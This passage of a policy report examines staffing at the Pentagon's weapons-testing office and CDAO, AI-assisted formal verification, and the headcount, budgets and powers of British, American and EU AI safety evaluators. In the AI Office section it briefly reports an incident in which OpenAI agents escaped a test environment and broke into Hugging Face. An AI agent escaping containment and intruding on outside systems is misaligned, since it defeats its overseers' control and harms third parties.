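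The Pentagon's best argument for the cut is that the services still do the testing, so DOT&E's smaller staff means losing a second opinion but not the tests. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* reports that a former senior defence official doubted the cut would make equipment less safe, because the services have their own testing organisations. The official said looser testing standards would be a more serious worry.

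DOT&E's second opinion matters most when a service badly wants a weapon. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the clout to get faults fixed, whereas DOT&E could report them to Congress. The reorganisation also reduced DOT&E's influence. It abolished the posts of the senior executives who had served as deputy directors, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals, and gave their role to more junior staff.

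The argument that some of DOT&E's work was redundant also depends on the services keeping their own testers. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon had accounted for reductions in the services' testing. DOT&E plans to study the effect of recent cuts to testing staff across the department. If the services have also lost many testers, less of DOT&E's work was redundant than Hegseth's review supposed.

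Critics also make weak arguments. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the KC-46 refuelling tanker as an example of the problems DOT&E is supposed to prevent. The remote camera system that its crew use to guide the refuelling boom did not work as intended and needed a substantial redesign. But this happened while the office was fully staffed, so the example is better evidence that weapons need testing than that DOT&E stops faulty ones. Warren's office also cites press reports that the cut was retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, but this remains an allegation.

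The Pentagon could have strengthened its case by publishing the review behind the memo. Congress ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but DOT&E had not submitted it by May 2026. Congress has also required the defense secretary to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties.

### What the cut reveals about talent

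After the cut, action officers described shallower oversight and the office shortened its list, as one would expect if staff numbers had been limiting the work. But the Pentagon also took away contractors, data, secure rooms and senior posts at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from having fewer civilians. Restoring either the office's posts or its contracts, but not both, would be a cleaner test.

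The cut does not show that testers were scarce, because the Pentagon dismissed people who were willing to stay. About a sixth of the office's 126 posts were empty before the cut, but slow hiring could explain those vacancies even if there were enough candidates.

A deliberate staff cut can still lead to a shortage. The testers who left have skills that contractors and AI companies also want. If the Pentagon decides in a few years that it needs them back, it will have to recruit them despite capped pay and slow security clearances, and the most experienced testers will be the hardest to attract.

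### The Responsible AI Division

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. CDAO has a small Responsible AI division, which CDAO officials said is meant to speed up the use of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The services and defence agencies apply the approach to their own systems, so the division's size affects how much help they get rather than how many tests they run.

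A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring after its move under the research and engineering chief. They did not cite a lack of candidates. At the time, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each member of the division. With all ten posts filled, there would still have been about 38 for each member.

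In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division's vacancies may have contributed, but the plan gave many of the tasks to other parts of the department. Checking whether the division's own tasks fell further behind than the rest would be a fairer test of the vacancies' effect.

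The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies discuss shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. This fits the idea that a small staff busy building tools will put off checking and coordinating. But convening a council takes a few people a few hours a month, so managers could have kept it going even with three staff.

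Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the lapse that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble finding out how others were working while setting up their own rules. The council still has no charter that fixes its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and to address the division's need for staff.

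More testers would not have solved every problem that GAO found. In mid-2025 GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that no requirement for their system matched the principles of Responsible AI, four had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs after it entered service. Ten examples cannot represent all 378, but these answers concern decisions that officials should make before testing begins, because testers cannot check a system against a requirement that nobody wrote.

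Other obstacles were technical or legal. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much military AI runs. The Air Force would also still have trouble with opaque models if it were fully staffed, because testers can see inside a supplier's model only if the contract gives them the right.

### How far AI can replace testers

If AI could do part of a tester's job, small offices could oversee more systems. Warren's letter asked how DOT&E would measure its success in duties that automation and AI might take on. Much of an action officer's work is reading, and AI could compare a test plan with a weapon's requirements, search recordings for anomalies and draft parts of a report. An officer with 4.7 programmes would then have more time for important judgements. The office would still have to check the AI's work and put its data on a secure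 network that the AI could use.

AI could help most with formal verification, which replaces some testing with mathematical proof. An ordinary test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results, so it can miss failures on other inputs. In formal verification, someone first states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area". A person or an AI then writes a proof that the property holds for every input in a defined set. A small program, the proof checker, checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

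In the past, few organisations had the resources for formal verification. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and repairing bugs. The work, done with the company Theorem, shows that AI can now do a kind of checking that almost no testing office had the staff for.

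Military software would benefit from proofs that it has no memory errors, because attackers often use these errors to take over systems. Proofs could also cover rules that engineers can state exactly, such as a rule that a drone's software never sends a firing command unless an operator has approved the target. Without a proof, testers would have to look for violations by trying many sequences of messages, and they could still miss one that breaks the rule.

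Each proof covers only the property and conditions it states. Suppose a proof shows that a program that does one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or faults in the chip. It also does not show that the software does its job. A program that labelled every vehicle in a video as hostile could still be proved memory-safe.

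Nobody can define exactly how an enemy truck looks through dust at dusk, so engineers cannot prove that a model will always recognize one. They can verify the ordinary software around the model, but they have to measure the model's accuracy on examples. The hard part is deciding which examples resemble the war that the military expects to fight. When METR's staff asked AI models to design new evaluations, they found the models poor at this kind of judgement.

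Proofs of this kind also require the source code. Contractors own much of the code in American weapons, so the Pentagon would need contracts that let its testers or their AI tools examine it. If a contractor supplied its own proofs, the government could run the proof checker itself, which would be better than accepting a test report. It would still need an engineer who could tell whether the contractor had proved the right property.

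Measuring reliability in the field takes many trials, however clever the analyst. If a system succeeds in n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 successful trials in a row, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a missile's failure rate is about 14 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 299 successes in a row, which is more missiles than most programmes can afford to fire, and even then the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

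Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, and AI agents could set up and run thousands of them overnight. But the results are reliable only where the simulation is accurate, and testers need live trials to find out where it is wrong. DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing new weapons faster than the Pentagon can build accurate, validated models of them. Closing that gap takes programmers, intelligence about the weapons, test ranges that can imitate them, and people who understand both the weapons and the ranges.

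## How governments staff their AI safety evaluators

Civilian bodies that test advanced AI models need many of the same skills as military testers, and they compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced in November 2023, examines leading models before and after release, with the companies' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also works by voluntary agreement. The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, enforces the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and fine their providers.

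| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 in August 2025 | Perhaps 33, judging by its budget | More than 140 in 2026 |
| Staff on advanced models | More than 100 technical staff | Included above | 36 to 40 in its safety unit |
| Budget | £66 million a year | About $15 million a year | €46.5 million at the start |
| Pay | Above usual civil service rates | Main federal scale stops at $197,200 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
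| Power over AI companies | None | None | Can demand documents and access, run evaluations and impose fines |

The AI Safety Institute began in 2023 and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it appears as CAISI in most of the evidence.

### Staff and budgets

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, up from about 90 in August 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the earlier figure and puts the institute's total staff at 250. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of funding at the current rate.

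NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the American centre's tasks but not its headcount. A rough estimate is possible from the work of IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It assumes that each employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads such as offices. It then adds 10 per cent for other overheads, and on top of that 10 per cent for outside contracts and 8 per cent for compute:

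$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per employee

At that rate, CAISI's $15 million a year pays for about 33 people, not counting any staff lent by other agencies. NIST (2026) plans to raise the centre's core budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which would pay for about 62. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million, enough for about 185 people, to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Britain already spends about $89 million.

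The AI Office has more staff than CAISI, but most work on things other than safety, such as promoting AI in Europe. The Commission's technology chief told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a total of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit together.

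None of the three bodies appears to publish an attrition rate. Transformer found that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and one had gone the other way. AISI has also changed leaders, with an interim director listed on its website in mid-2026 and a permanent one in post by September.

### What they have tested

In April 2026 AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

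CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI did not need the developer's permission. A small evaluator can always test open-weight models, but the most capable models are usually closed.

The AI Office began using its new powers by asking for documents, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Asking for documents takes fewer engineers than testing a model, though someone still has to judge the answers.

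### Whether higher pay worked

AISI pays more than the civil service usually does, and it grew much faster than the AI Office. Its growth is the best available evidence that higher pay helps governments recruit evaluators, but the two bodies also differed in other ways. AISI started with more than twice the money. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, whereas the AI Office can hire only EU citizens. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

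Neither AISI nor the AI Office comes close to matching pay at AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. AISI still hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google, so some experts will accept much lower pay for this work. The pay cut may deter others, but nobody has counted how many.

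Slow hiring probably hurt the AI Office as much as low pay did. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that candidates had taken other jobs during a hiring process that lasted several months. Those candidates presumably knew the salary when they applied, so faster decisions might have secured some of them without higher pay. The office was also slow to fill its top scientific job. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

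In autumn 2025 the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Several months later it had only a little over 140. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that in November 2025 the office also planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement.

The next round of hiring keeps many of the same rules. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard selection test. The Commission can extend the initial one-year contracts to at most six years. Even if everyone stayed for the full six years, a sixth of these staff would leave each year, about the rate at which SDC, the company that programmed SAGE, lost its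 trainees.

In the United States, IFP wants CAISI to use special hiring authorities to pay its senior researchers more than the main federal pay scale allows. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035. It is too early to say whether higher pay would attract enough experts, because the centre's budget has so far limited how many posts it can offer.

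Training more researchers would help only slowly. AI Forge, a programme run by DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, could give CAISI more researchers to recruit, but they could just as easily join AI companies. IFP also estimates that CAISI would have no staff to spare for work with DARPA even with a budget of $26 million.

### How small bodies manage

CAISI can borrow staff from other agencies, and from universities under a federal scheme for temporary assignments. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that could not sustain even a minimal version of the centre. In March 2026, CAISI also invited outside AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

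The EU relies on outside advisers. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). If each expert gives 20 days a year, the panel adds the equivalent of five or six full-time staff. The experts may bring knowledge that the office lacks, but they cannot run its daily work.

Outside organisations also do some of the testing. CAISI's remit includes agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, and AISI has more than £15 million for research grants. The nonprofit METR, for example, is not bound by government pay scales when it hires. A government still needs some staff of its own to judge METR's findings, and METR depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

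Sharing tools saves the most work, because several bodies can run a test that one of them built. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In October 2026 it released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did and check their interpretation against the record. Reading those records is one of the slowest parts of evaluation. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

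IFP expects most tests to last many years before they need major changes, which would let CAISI hire more engineers at first and later move them to other work. That is probably too optimistic. If other tests go out of date as fast as METR's measure of task length has, CAISI will always need engineers to build new ones.

Developers can also save evaluators work by giving them early access, running tests on company machines and explaining odd results. AISI says its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. However, the evaluator then depends on the company for much of what it knows.

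### Evaluators who come from the companies

Many of the best-qualified evaluators have worked for the companies they test, and some may hope to work for one later. A former employee may still own shares in the company, have friends there and share its assumptions. Someone who expects to join a company has a reason not to embarrass it. Any resulting bias would be hard to detect, because it would lead evaluators to skip a test or soften the wording of a report.

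People also move from government to AI companies. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. ARIA does not test models, but the question also applies to bodies that do.

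The usual defense of hiring evaluators from AI companies is that nobody else has the skills. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that good rules need people who understand in detail how companies train and deploy models. This argument is strongest for the newest techniques, which companies often keep secret, and weaker for the rest of the work. AISI also hires from universities and nonprofits, and an expert in biology or computer security can judge whether a model's help would be dangerous without having trained one.

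An evaluator could also have former company staff build the tests and people with no ties to the developer decide which results to publish. Governments could require evaluation staff to sell their shares and wait before joining a company they had tested. The AI Office's new posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. A long ban on joining AI companies, though, would deter many of the young researchers these bodies want.

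Borrowing staff from companies would be even riskier. Japan's Fifth Generation project did this successfully, but its borrowed researchers were not evaluating their employers' products.

When testing is voluntary, even an evaluator with no company ties has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes one report can refuse access next time. One advantage of the EU's approach is its legal right of access, which can remove that pressure when conflict-of-interest rules cannot.

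### Legal powers and the staff to use them

The AI Office can demand documents, request access to models, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also interview company employees during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Many people think it has too few staff to use these powers properly. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise the enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued for more than 200.

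One of the office's biggest problems in 2026 was uncertainty about its legal powers, which more staff would not have solved. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model, so it was unclear whether the office could act, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

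In late 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several bills to create a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law.

The table estimates how many evaluators a regulator with both duties would need. The numbers of companies, models and people are guesses. The low case covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, the three risks CAISI concentrates on. The other cases cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction (counted as one area), the four areas in which the AI Office wants specialists. The table assumes that each evaluator works 44 weeks a year, that there is one support worker for every eight technical staff, and that each person costs $454,000, as in IFP's figures.

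| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with resident evaluators | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Evaluators at each company | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Models tested a year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Risk areas for each model | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Work on each area | 3 people for 4 weeks | 4 people for 6 weeks | 5 people for 8 weeks |
| Staff building tests for each area | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Resident evaluators** | 12 | 36 | 100 |
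| **Staff testing models** | 8 | 44 | 109 |
| **Staff building tests** | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| **Support staff** | 4 | 15 | 34 |
| **Total** | 39 | 135 | 303 |
| **Annual cost** | $18 million | $61 million | $138 million |

In the middle case, for example, testing 20 models in four areas, with four people spending six weeks on each model in each area, takes 1,920 weeks of work a year, or about 44 people. The total of 135 people is more than twice the staff that CAISI's planned 2027 budget would pay for. That total excludes lawyers and investigators, whom the AI Office is hiring alongside its technical specialists, and CAISI's existing work on standards.

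Better tools could shorten each test, but more frequent releases would raise the number of tests. The number of resident evaluators needed is the least certain part of the estimate. Three people at a company could attend meetings and read safety reports, but they could not follow thousands of experiments. Ten might be able to check a useful sample. A regulator would also need to rotate them, or they might start to see problems from the company's point of view.

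### What limits each body most

The United States has enough AI researchers to fill these posts. CSET's 2022 survey drew on a pool of about 31,000 of them. The middle case needs 120 technical staff, or 0.4 per cent of that pool, and the high case needs less than 1 per cent. But a regulator would need a much larger share of the researchers who understand frontier models well, qualify for government work and would accept government pay, and nobody knows how large that group is.

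CAISI's main constraint is money. It cannot hire for posts it has no budget to create, so the present evidence does not show a labour shortage there. More money would not solve all its problems, however. Reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models prompted Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the centre has about 33 staff, the plan would affect about one in eleven of them.

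Access to models is a more serious problem for AISI than staff numbers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Later in the year, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute had more than 100 technical staff, but they could not test the model without access to it.

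The institute was also reorganised in 2026, when the new government disbanded its parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes about a year, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to reply to a meeting request. The delay may be a sign of overwork, but not necessarily of a shortage of AI engineers, since arranging a meeting doesn't require them.

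Compute matters less than money or access. IFP's $84 million budget includes only about $6 million for compute, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Evaluators also need secure places to run dangerous tests, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. AISI wrote in October 2026 that it had recently strengthened its test environment and still had work to do.

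The EU's AI Office has legal powers and a right to see models, but it has struggled to fill its posts, so a shortage of people is its most likely limit. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that very few AI experts have European nationality, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. EU rules shrink the pool further by restricting the hiring of non-Europeans. If the Commission let the office hire them for technical posts, as AISI does, and made offers within weeks, it would soon learn how much of the shortage was due to pay.
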